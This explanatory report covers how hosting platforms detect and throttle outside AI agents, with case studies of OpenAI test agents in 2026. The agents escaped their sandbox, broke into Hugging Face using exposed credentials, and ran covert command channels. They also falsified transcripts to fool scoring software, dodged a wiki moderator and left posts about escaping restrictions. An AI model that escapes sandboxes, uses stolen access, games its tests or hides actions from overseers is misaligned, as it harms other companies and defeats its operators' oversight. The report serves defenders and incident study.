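# How cloud and model-hosting platforms detect and throttle AI agents run by other companies

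## What a platform can see of another company's agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between them. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator. Agents that write software or train models do much of their work on other companies' platforms, which host models, data or code, or rent out computing power. Platforms have always dealt with automated clients, and most of their tools against abuse predate agents. But agents make it harder to recognize who is using the platform. The same software can work for a paying customer in one session and an intruder in the next, and the platform often cannot tell whether it is dealing with an agent or a person, or who operates the agent.

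A model hub stores models and datasets and lets account holders download and publish them. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. Its command-line program, described in the company's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026), lets a person or an agent upload and download files, create repositories, propose changes and start jobs on Hugging Face's processors. A notebook host, such as Google Colab, lets users write code on a web page and runs it on the host's machines, often with a free graphics processor (GPU). A serverless GPU provider, such as Modal, starts a container (a package of code and everything it needs to run) when a request arrives, and charges for the time it runs. An agent can start one container or several hundred. Notebook hosts and serverless providers both keep customers apart with sandboxes, isolated environments in which code can run without reaching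 other systems. The categories overlap, since Hugging Face's jobs are rented computing power too. The difference still matters for detection, because a hub operator sees files being uploaded and downloaded, while a company that runs the code can watch what it does.

Most of this traffic goes through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are built for programs, rather than through pages made for people. A script that fetches a dataset every night is a bot, and nobody minds it. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, makes a similar point about the web as a whole in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026): "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A well-formed request can also be part of an attack. The security firm Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) found that 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted APIs, often using well-formed requests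 and a successful login.

Bots now account for most traffic even on ordinary websites, according to firms that filter it. Imperva put bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on 3 June 2026 that bots had overtaken people, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that bots made 57.5% of requests. Each firm measures only its own customers' traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an analyst who says such figures differ because no provider has access to activity across the whole web. Counting requests is also a poor way to compare people with agents, because one question to a research agent can trigger some twenty searches, as an engineer points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*.

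Most of these bots are not agents, either. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of data from the security firm HUMAN Security, reports that agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, while crawlers that collect training data made up 68%. More than 95% of that traffic concerned retail, media or travel, so these figures are a poor guide to traffic on a model hub.

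### Four questions instead of one

Before acting on a client, a platform needs to determine whether the client is automated, whether a language model or only a fixed script controls it, who operates it, and whether the platform permits what the client is doing.

A platform can detect that a session is automated without being able to tell which company's product it is or whether a language model is steering it. Castle, a company that sells fraud detection, tested four agent products on a page full of detection scripts (the browser version in its logs suggests mid-2025) and found signs of automation in all of them. One was Browserbase, a service that rents out browsers for programs to drive. Its session was plainly automated, but nothing in it distinguished Browserbase from anyone else using the same automation software. Castle had run that session with a fixed script instead of a language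 model, and the traces it found came from the automation software, which a model would have used in the same way.

OpenAI's agent was the only one of the four that cryptographically signed its requests, so Castle could verify that they came from OpenAI. Castle couldn't tell from the signature whether the agent had permission for what it was doing. It notes that the same signed agent could be completing someone's purchase or testing stolen passwords.

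The company that makes an agent may not be its operator, the party that runs it. A developer who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a laptop is the operator of that agent. When OpenAI runs an assistant on its own machines for a subscriber, OpenAI is the operator, and the platform may know the subscriber only as an account. A platform with a complaint has to address the developer in the first case and OpenAI in the second.

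### The evidence, layer by layer

Cloudflare divides the evidence a website has about a client into three kinds: data the client has to send, such as its network address; data it can choose to send, such as its name; and the server's own observations, such as the time of the request. A platform that holds accounts and runs code has more evidence than a website does.

Every request carries an IP address, and public registers show which company holds it. The platform can usually use this to tell whether the client is in a data centre, an office or a home. A client can't invent an address, because the reply wouldn't reach it, but it can send requests through someone else's. Skyvern, another agent in Castle's test, used American home and internet-provider connections, some of them AT&T's. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of changing both its networks and its declared name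 after websites blocked its crawler. A platform may also mistake many people for one client, because everyone in an office or on a VPN may share an address. Cloudflare describes setting a higher limit for shared addresses, which might get 100 requests a second where a single client gets 10. On a GPU provider or a model hub, a data-centre address is little reason for suspicion, because honest customers' programs run in data centres too.

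The user-agent string is a line of text that a client sends to name its software, but nothing forces the client to name it truthfully. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that served different invented facts to each visiting program, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites to learn which visitor had collected data for which chatbot. Many of the chatbots fetched pages under the name of an ordinary browser, and some rotated through several such names.

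Hugging Face identifies cooperative clients better because its own software names the agent. Coding agents set certain environment variables, and the company's Python library and command-line program read them and add the agent's name to each request. By early June 2026, about two months after the tagging began, Hugging Face had counted 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests for Claude Code, and 34,800 users and 36.4 million requests for OpenAI's Codex.

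The count covers only declared agents, which are agents that tell the platform what they are, in this way or another. According to Hugging Face's published usage data, 38% of tagged requests in June came from agents with no registered name, down from 60% in May. The figures exclude requests that reach the hub directly, without the library. The tag identifies the software, not the operator, so every company that runs Claude Code has the same tag.

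A platform can also see traits that few programmers set by hand. When a client opens an encrypted (TLS) connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list vary with the software library. A Python script that identifies itself as Chrome therefore tends to send a list that differs from Chrome's. The headers of web (HTTP) requests vary in a similar way. Such traits form a fingerprint, a technical or behavioural profile that lets a platform recognise a client without its cooperation.

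A TLS fingerprint identifies a library, which thousands of unrelated customers may share. It doesn't help detect an agent that drives a real browser. Castle found that the TLS behaviour of OpenAI's agent matched stock Chrome. Castle's more detailed tests, such as checking how the client draws emojis and uncommon fonts, need a browser that runs the page's scripts. A program that calls an API doesn't run any, so the platforms with the most agent traffic can observe the fewest of these traits.

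An account also gives the platform an email address, a sign-up date, and perhaps a phone number and a payment card. These details link a client to someone the platform can bill, and they link accounts that share a card. They are harder to fake than a user-agent string, but how much harder depends on what the platform asks for. If it asks only for an email address, a client that loses one account can open another and leave its bad reputation behind. Cloudflare describes the open web generally in the same way. If the platform also requires a card, a stolen one may work until its owner complains.

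Programs that use an API usually send an access token instead of a password. The token is a secret string that lets a program act as a given account. Because tokens are practically impossible to guess, a token is strong evidence of which account a request belongs to, but weak evidence of who holds it, since people paste tokens into an agent's settings, share them with colleagues and sometimes publish them by accident. The same ambiguity affects GitHub, the code host. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* sorts agents there by how visible their work is, and agents in one class have no public signature because they work through the developer's own identity.

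The timing of requests is easy to record but hard to interpret. An agent tends to alternate bursts of requests with gaps while the model works out its next step, but a person with a few scripts can produce much the same pattern. Volume per user is more informative. Hugging Face gives the example of an agent with 30% of requests and 8% of users, which points to a small group running heavy automated pipelines. Working hours are of limited use because some agents are also less active at weekends. Amplifying's figures show daily activity falling at weekends by 28% for the coding agent Devin and 14% for Claude Code, presumably because people set them to work, while that of a third agent, Jules, did not fall. An agent can disguise its timing by slowing down, but it then gets less done, which is part of what the platform wanted.

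The last layer is the workload, which only a company that runs the code can see in full. A notebook host or GPU provider can measure how heavily a job uses the processor, how long it runs and which outside addresses it contacts. This evidence is the hardest to fake, because a job can't mine cryptocurrency without doing the computation. However, it mostly helps the platform judge whether a job is allowed. Processor load doesn't identify the operator, since a training run looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. To learn more, the platform would have to read the code and data, which customers pay to keep private.

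Detection systems therefore combine layers. Akamai, which delivers and filters web traffic like Cloudflare, advises using at least two factors to identify even bots that give their names, to keep out impostors. Combining evidence reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems that made mistakes on real traffic produced "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%.

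### From slowing to suspension

Given those error rates, a platform has good reason to start with measures that do little harm if it has misidentified the client. The gentlest is to slow the client down by delaying answers or putting its jobs at the back of the queue. The next is to cap its usage. A rate limit restricts the number of requests in a given period, counted per address, account, access token or organisation, and a GPU provider can cap the number of containers that run at once. Throttling means slowing or capping a client without blocking it.

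A platform can throttle a client without knowing what it is. Cloudflare gives the example of a service built for 100 requests a second that receives 200. The service has to drop some, and without other evidence it can only drop them at random, which keeps the load within capacity but is unfair to wanted clients. But Hugging Face observes that agents readily repeat a command after a timeout, so a platform that slows an agent without telling it to wait may get more requests.

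A challenge asks the client to do something that is difficult or resource-intensive for a program, such as solving a picture puzzle. On a website, this stops simple bots but also inconveniences people. The same challenge on an API stops nearly everyone, because a legitimate nightly script can't solve the puzzle either. Platforms that depend on API traffic therefore have to issue the challenge earlier, when somebody opens an account or creates an access token.

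A platform can go further and demand identification. It can require signed requests, each with a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder sent it. It can ask for attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or a trusted party about what software is running or who stands behind it. Or it can verify the customer's legal identity through a know-your-customer check. Honest users lose some privacy under all of these methods, and Cloudflare warns of a web where sites demand an account before they show anything.

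To suspend a client, the platform revokes its token, closes its account or refuses its whole network, though the client may return under another name. A mistaken suspension does much more harm on a cloud or model-hosting platform than on a news site, because the account may hold a company's models and the services its own customers depend on. Akamai argues for acting only against the user who makes an agent misbehave. To do that, the platform must be able to tell the agent's users apart, which it can't do from an address or signature they all share.

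### Why platforms cannot shut agents out

Consumer products have made it harder to justify avoiding these distinctions by banning agents altogether. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. Each has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch notice. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan. They can now sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), and Plus users in the United States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT. The tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* range from starting a refund request to building a website.

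Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a rival agent, Muse, on 8 September. It can order groceries or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Such agents also work on sites other than shops. The password manager 1Password advertises logins for Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude, and gives building an app in GitHub as one example.

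An agent of this kind gives the platform conflicting evidence. The account and card are genuine, and the customer has agreed to the login. But a Dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, as Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains, so a long-standing customer suddenly appears to connect from a data centre. A rule that treats this as a sign of a stolen account will lock out people who are using a product as its maker intended. Coding agents raise the same problem on a model hub, where, according to Hugging Face, they act "almost always on behalf of a person".

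A ban would also block the wrong agents, because those that declare themselves are the easiest to block. Castle thinks this is why most vendors build their agents to blend in. If a platform blocked every declared agent, the remaining honest operators would have a reason to stop declaring theirs, and the platform would lose the evidence that is easiest to collect.

An agent in a genuine account can still do harm. After a user approves a Dot's login, the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI concedes that its protections against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but do not remove it. A platform can therefore receive requests that its customer never wanted, even when the account is in good standing and the platform knows the agent's operator.

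## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Modal, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers reached the internet without permission and broke into the servers that run Hugging Face's public service. For much of that time they worked from a container on Modal that a customer had left open. Other OpenAI agents had already used exposed Hugging Face access tokens in May. Hugging Face didn't find out that the July agents were OpenAI's until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

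Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which worked from its own server logs, and OpenAI, which had records of what its agents did and wrote. OpenAI published a technical report in August that draws on those records. It also let in three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they say these tools were often unreliable.

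### Exposed tokens in May

On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a protein database file. The run had internet access through a cache that OpenAI controlled. When its other searches for the file failed, the agent tried Hugging Face because it inferred that the exercise might come from there. It used an access token that a Hugging Face user had exposed publicly, so the platform received a request from a real account with a valid token.

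OpenAI's report describes this as a search for a file, but the agents may have gone further. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, starting on 13 May. According to the Reuters story, carried in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), he and others who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map or test parts of the network, but they found no sign that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that its report had covered the 13 May event and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Hugging Face did not comment, so it isn't clear whether anyone there noticed the files in May.

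On 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One agent then set up a small web proxy in a Space, an app that Hugging Face hosts for a user. A proxy forwards other people's requests from its own address, so a site that received traffic through this one would have traced it to Hugging Face.

Each of these steps is normal on a model hub, where people often create repositories with scripts and host small web apps. But one operator's agents were using the tokens of several unrelated people, which is unusual. Hugging Face could have detected this only if the requests shared some other trait, such as a network address.

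Finding exposed tokens is easier than working out who has been using them. A platform knows what its own tokens look like, so it can search public files for them and revoke any it finds. Some owners' programs would stop working, but a token that anyone can copy is unsafe anyway.

OpenAI found no evidence connecting the activity of 26 May with the July intrusion, and says it took place in an unrelated research workload. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found a link between the earlier probing and July. Wiedermann-Moeller still believes that catching the agents in May could have prevented what followed. It might have done so indirectly, because OpenAI trained the model behind most of the July intrusion during a period when agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages through a flaw in its setup. Closing those routes in May might have produced a model that behaved differently.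 OpenAI could have closed them, and one of its internal teams had seen some of the activity around 26 May. Hugging Face could have revoked the tokens and reported the misuse, if it had known whom to report it to.

### Five days in July

The July agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must build a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet, but they got out through an internal service that supplied software packages.

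Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. By 04:01 the agents were running commands with full administrator rights in the container on Modal, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the platform, checked that the accounts could write to it, and posted the credentials where other agents could pick them up.

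The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. They built and uploaded datasets that made the company's processing service disclose secrets from its servers and then run the agents' code. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 workers, the servers that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from having access to a single worker to having administrator rights on several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. On Sunday they moved through the internal network and reached private source code. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access.

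The agents controlled the captured workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A script on a worker fetched a file of commands from the dataset every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. If all 41 workers had done this at once, they would have made about eight requests a second, not far below the average for all the traffic that Hugging Face had attributed to Claude Code by early June. The real rate was probably lower, because the workers may never have all run together. Even so, one obscure dataset was receiving a lot of traffic from inside Hugging Face.

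Other traffic was harder to spot. One workload encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset, where they would have looked like any other binary files. Outside Hugging Face, the agents passed messages through paste sites and services that record incoming requests, using more than a hundred single-use addresses. As noze points out, a filter that blocks disreputable sites won't stop this, because these sites have good reputations.

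#### How large the intrusion was

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident, counts 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups. The actions include the work in the Modal container. noze gives the daily figures.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
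| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

These figures count recovered actions, not web requests. The total can't include every poll, because a single worker polling every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day. On the busiest day, the agents averaged about five recovered actions a minute, which is few for a site with Hugging Face's traffic. A cap on total requests might not have caught the steps that did the damage.

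Hugging Face could recover the agents' actions but couldn't easily tell how many agents there were. Its first disclosure described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, while coverage of its later timeline mostly refers to a single agent. Using OpenAI's transcripts, Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 agents had posted on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's package service, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

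Because these agents shared credentials and techniques, an agent that lost one account could try another from the board, and the rest could carry on. If each agent had used its own account, suspending that account would have stopped the agent.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off the agents' access, but their activity had already begun to fall, and at least part of that decline probably had nothing to do with Hugging Face. In the transcripts, activity on the message board peaked on 11 July, and many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The number of actions Hugging Face counted fell by half that day, before it had cut the agents off.

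The investigators also disagree somewhat about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. It found that they had accessed five datasets of answers to security challenges, and found no sign that they had accessed other customer content. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Hugging Face's reading was reasonable given what the agents took, but it could not tell from the logs what they meant to do with it.

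Some defences worked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents twice failed to enter the main production database because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. They also proposed a change to internal code, apparently hoping that an automated build system would run it and reveal more credentials, but controls on that system blocked the attempt. Neither defence required anyone to decide whether the client was a person or an agent.

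### How Hugging Face caught it

Hugging Face reported on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Its servers constantly produce security telemetry, including logs and warnings from monitoring software. The company uses a language model to sort through the warnings, most of which turn out to be harmless, and says it discovered the compromise by correlating several signals.

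According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Hugging Face's AI tools pieced together a number of minor warnings and worked out that they belonged to one larger attack. But the resulting alert ranked below critical, so it didn't page the on-call team straight away. Hugging Face said it lost valuable response time because of this mistake. In its summary of the same timeline, noze says the signals were never combined while the attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's first disclosure. The two accounts agree that the warning existed and that its priority was too low.

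The timing made this worse, because the agents did most of their damage over a weekend. They spent about two and a half days inside the network before staff shut down the vulnerable dataset service and cut off their internal access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". That is probably the most useful change for detection, because the tools had found the intrusion, and the delay came afterwards.

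Hugging Face also fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, cut off the processing containers' access to cloud credentials, and replaced some shared permissions with narrower ones. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

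According to Hugging Face's description so far, its detection system first recognised an attack on the company's servers. The company then inferred that an AI agent was responsible from the number of actions, the short-lived sandboxes and the way the command channel kept moving between public services. A platform can therefore catch an agent that is attacking it without being able to recognise agents in general. This method is much less useful against an agent that only misuses someone's account, as in May, because nothing on the platform's own servers behaves strangely in that case.

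#### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted language models to do most of the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent them to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and the guardrails treated analyzing an attack the same way as launching one.

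The providers had a problem similar to Hugging Face's. They could see what the client was sending, but their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder by the content alone. In principle, a provider could tell the two apart by checking who the customer was, but the guardrails evidently didn't factor in that Hugging Face was a well-known company in the middle of an incident.

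Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which it ran on its own hardware. It says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it, but says this isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

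The agents had compressed and encoded most of what they took, so an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. Revoking only the credentials readable in plain text would have left the other three quarters working.

### The container at Modal

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had set up a public interface that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandbox. "This was used by the rogue agent," he said in a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, adding that Modal's platform "wasn't compromised".

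OpenAI's report supports him. The application needed no login, and the agent gained administrator rights inside the customer's container without reaching Modal's own systems. The application was a version of CyberGym, an earlier security test by the Berkeley group that led the work on ExploitGym. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg that he didn't know who had put it on Modal, and that whoever did had not secured it.

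Bubna's statement concerns the barrier between one customer and the rest of Modal's platform. That barrier appears to have held, but the agents still used Modal's computers to attack another company for several days. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Willison (2026), they used the container as "a control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". Bubna's statement doesn't settle whether Modal could have noticed the attack.

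Like any GPU provider, Modal could measure the container's load and traffic from outside, but it couldn't inspect the programs inside without intruding on the customer's privacy. Inspection might not have helped much anyway. CyberGym is for testing attacks on software, so the customer presumably intended the container to hold attack code and receive commands from outside. A scanner looking for malicious programs would have raised the alarm during normal use too.

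The outgoing connections were more revealing. OpenAI reports that agents used the container to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, forward requests through short-lived tunnels, and post results to paste sites and Hugging Face repositories. A test application has little reason to do all of this, and a provider could see many of the destinations without reading any content. But each connection looks harmless on its own. On 12 July, an agent in the container used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face. To Modal, this would have looked like a customer downloading a dataset, which is one of the most common things people do on a GPU provider.

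Modal would have needed a record of how this customer's application usually behaved to detect the change, or a rule allowing applications of this kind to contact only a short list of addresses. The rule is simpler and doesn't depend on recognising an agent, but it would inconvenience the many customers who have good reasons to contact new addresses. Modal could also test for interfaces that let strangers run code without logging in, and warn their owners. Suspending the account would have stopped the traffic but harmed a customer who was both careless and a victim.

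Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because the agents had no account with Modal. They came in through an application that a real customer had made public, so even a perfect check would have identified only that customer, who wasn't running the agents.

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that OpenAI found four accounts besides the one at Modal, on four public services, that the agent had entered with exposed credentials. In its own report, OpenAI highlights an account on an artifact storage service, which it calls Organization 1. Agents kept stolen credentials and attack files there from 9 to 13 July, and the account later helped to identify the agents.

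### Matching the two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew what the attacker had done but not whose agents had done it. It thought the software resembled a framework for AI security research. It didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model that anyone could run. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

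OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At that point neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating a different problem. On 19 July, one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents were attacking the infrastructure around them. OpenAI says this attack was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. During the investigation, staff preserved files from the Organization 1 account, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

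Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two investigations concerned the same incident. In its written report, OpenAI says more cautiously that the match raised this possibility. Credentials can leak to more than one party, so a match alone doesn't prove who used them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

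Hugging Face had useful evidence but needed OpenAI to explain it. Outsiders may not recognize a hostname that doesn't contain the company's name. The shared storage account belonged to an unrelated user whose credentials had leaked, so tracing it would have led to the wrong person. If OpenAI's agents had operated only on other people's systems in July, there might have been no alert on 19 July and no match the next day.

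OpenAI had received other warnings, but Hugging Face and Modal could not see them or how OpenAI responded. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team told them they didn't need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the package service offline and fixed the flaws it had found, then resumed its security tests on 7 July. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

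Signed requests would probably not have helped platforms identify the July agents. OpenAI signs the requests of its consumer agent, but the July agents were not supposed to be on the internet, and they got out through a package server. An operator is unlikely to arrange signatures for traffic it believes it has blocked. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne has asked AI companies to release more data about incidents in which their agents affect other people's systems. Platforms could compare that data with their own logs. It would also help with other cases, because outside researchers have since connected OpenAI's agents with activity on other sites.

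Even OpenAI's own records may be inaccurate. The July agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scoring software to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though the falsifications they saw were small. Hugging Face's logs independently recorded the effects of those commands, so the logs are a useful check on OpenAI's account.

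### What the platforms could have noticed

The table lists signals that reached Hugging Face or Modal. Its last column gives a judgement of how easily a legitimate customer or a routine process could have produced each one. One signal is repeated device registration on Hugging Face's private network. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents registered devices there 181 times, often with new names and addresses, because their temporary environments kept disappearing.

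| Platform | Signal | Did anyone notice? | Would it fit ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exposed user tokens in use, May | Not known | Yes. Owners use tokens on many machines and share them with colleagues. |
| Hugging Face | Unusually formatted files sent from two accounts, May | Not known at the time. An outside researcher found the activity in September. | Partly. Hubs receive many damaged and experimental files. |
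| Hugging Face | Web proxy in a hosted app, May | Not known | Yes, as a small web app. |
| Hugging Face | Stolen or exposed credentials in use, July | Yes. It had replaced at least two by 20 July. | User tokens, yes. Internal credentials used from outside the company, rarely. |
| Hugging Face | Security warnings from production servers, July | Yes, but the alert had too low a priority. | Singly, often. Together, much less so. |
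| Hugging Face | Public dataset polled every five seconds | It found the hidden instructions afterwards. Whether the polling stood out at the time is not known. | Yes from a customer's script. No from its own processing workers. |
| Hugging Face | 181 device registrations on its private network | It counted them afterwards. Whether they raised an alert is not known. | Partly. Automated build machines also come and go. |
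| Hugging Face | Many short-lived sandboxes | Yes, by 16 July. | Yes. Software tests and serverless jobs look similar. |
| Modal | Outsiders running commands in a customer's container | Not known | Yes. The application allowed it. |
| Modal | Connections to tunnels, paste sites and Hugging Face | Not known | Singly, yes. The combination is odd for a test application. |

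## How outside researchers traced unlabelled agents to OpenAI

Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to learn whose agents had attacked it. In late August 2026, a few outsiders found another large group of OpenAI's agents without those records, by reading DSEwiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that agents left there and on a few similar sites between May and early July.

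The agents were working on timed research tasks, each a series of questions to answer from public sources, with only about a minute for some questions. OpenAI meant them to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way to post on the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI and the researchers regard this activity as separate from the July intrusion.

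### Six weeks on a dormant wiki

DSEwiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it about 20 times in the past decade. The agents' first posts there, on 24 May, were lists of links. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up. The pace jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, more than one a minute.

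The moderator was deleting pages by hand, in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent worked this out and announced a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last. Blocking authors one at a time would hardly have worked better. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-chosen names, or about five posts per name. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

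SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which still held most of their text. Some very short pages are permanently lost because the wiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters.

### Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

The researchers thought the writers were AI agents because the writers worked at superhuman speed and focused on technical questions of the kind AI companies use in tests, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. This suggested that an AI developer was behind the agents, but didn't show which one.

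About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, some of these agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, and a model can be wrong about who made it. A hoax seems unlikely, though, because the hoaxer would have had to write thousands of posts about topics such as American construction wages, on a wiki that almost nobody read, three months before anyone investigated. The names were a good lead, but the researchers needed evidence that was harder to fake.

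Network addresses helped trace the agents but could not identify OpenAI on their own. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits on DSEwiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The figure rules out a crowd of pranksters editing from home and is consistent with a single operator renting many computers. A few agents also used other clouds and Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts.

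The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when ChatGPT opens a web page in response to a user's request. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses of its declared crawlers, which helps sites recognise impostors. However, a genuine ChatGPT-User request shows only that somebody, possibly the moderator, asked ChatGPT about the page.

The best evidence came from people who only read the wiki. DSEwiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, and addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the log on 21 June. On 26 June there were 33 such addresses, and that day accounts for 30% of all the visits the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. Nobody had yet written about the agents, so OpenAI's staff had little reason to visit a forgotten German wiki unless they already knew what was on it. However, they might have been investigating another company's agents that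 were using OpenAI's name.

The abrupt stop makes that explanation much less likely. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped one day after the first visit from OpenAI. The moderator had been deleting their pages since early June without stopping them. If the agents had belonged to someone else, OpenAI could have read their posts but probably couldn't have halted them. The stop alone would prove little, since test runs end for many reasons and the burst in July shows that some agents could still write to the wiki. But the stop and the visits together are hard to explain any other way.

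The researchers couldn't see the agents' internal reasoning or OpenAI's logs and called their account a best guess, but they correctly identified OpenAI as the operator.

### What OpenAI confirmed and disputed

OpenAI told Reuters before publication that it couldn't respond to a report it had not seen. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged an investigation, but the company denied this. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said the agents' efforts to tamper with the website amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI also disputed.

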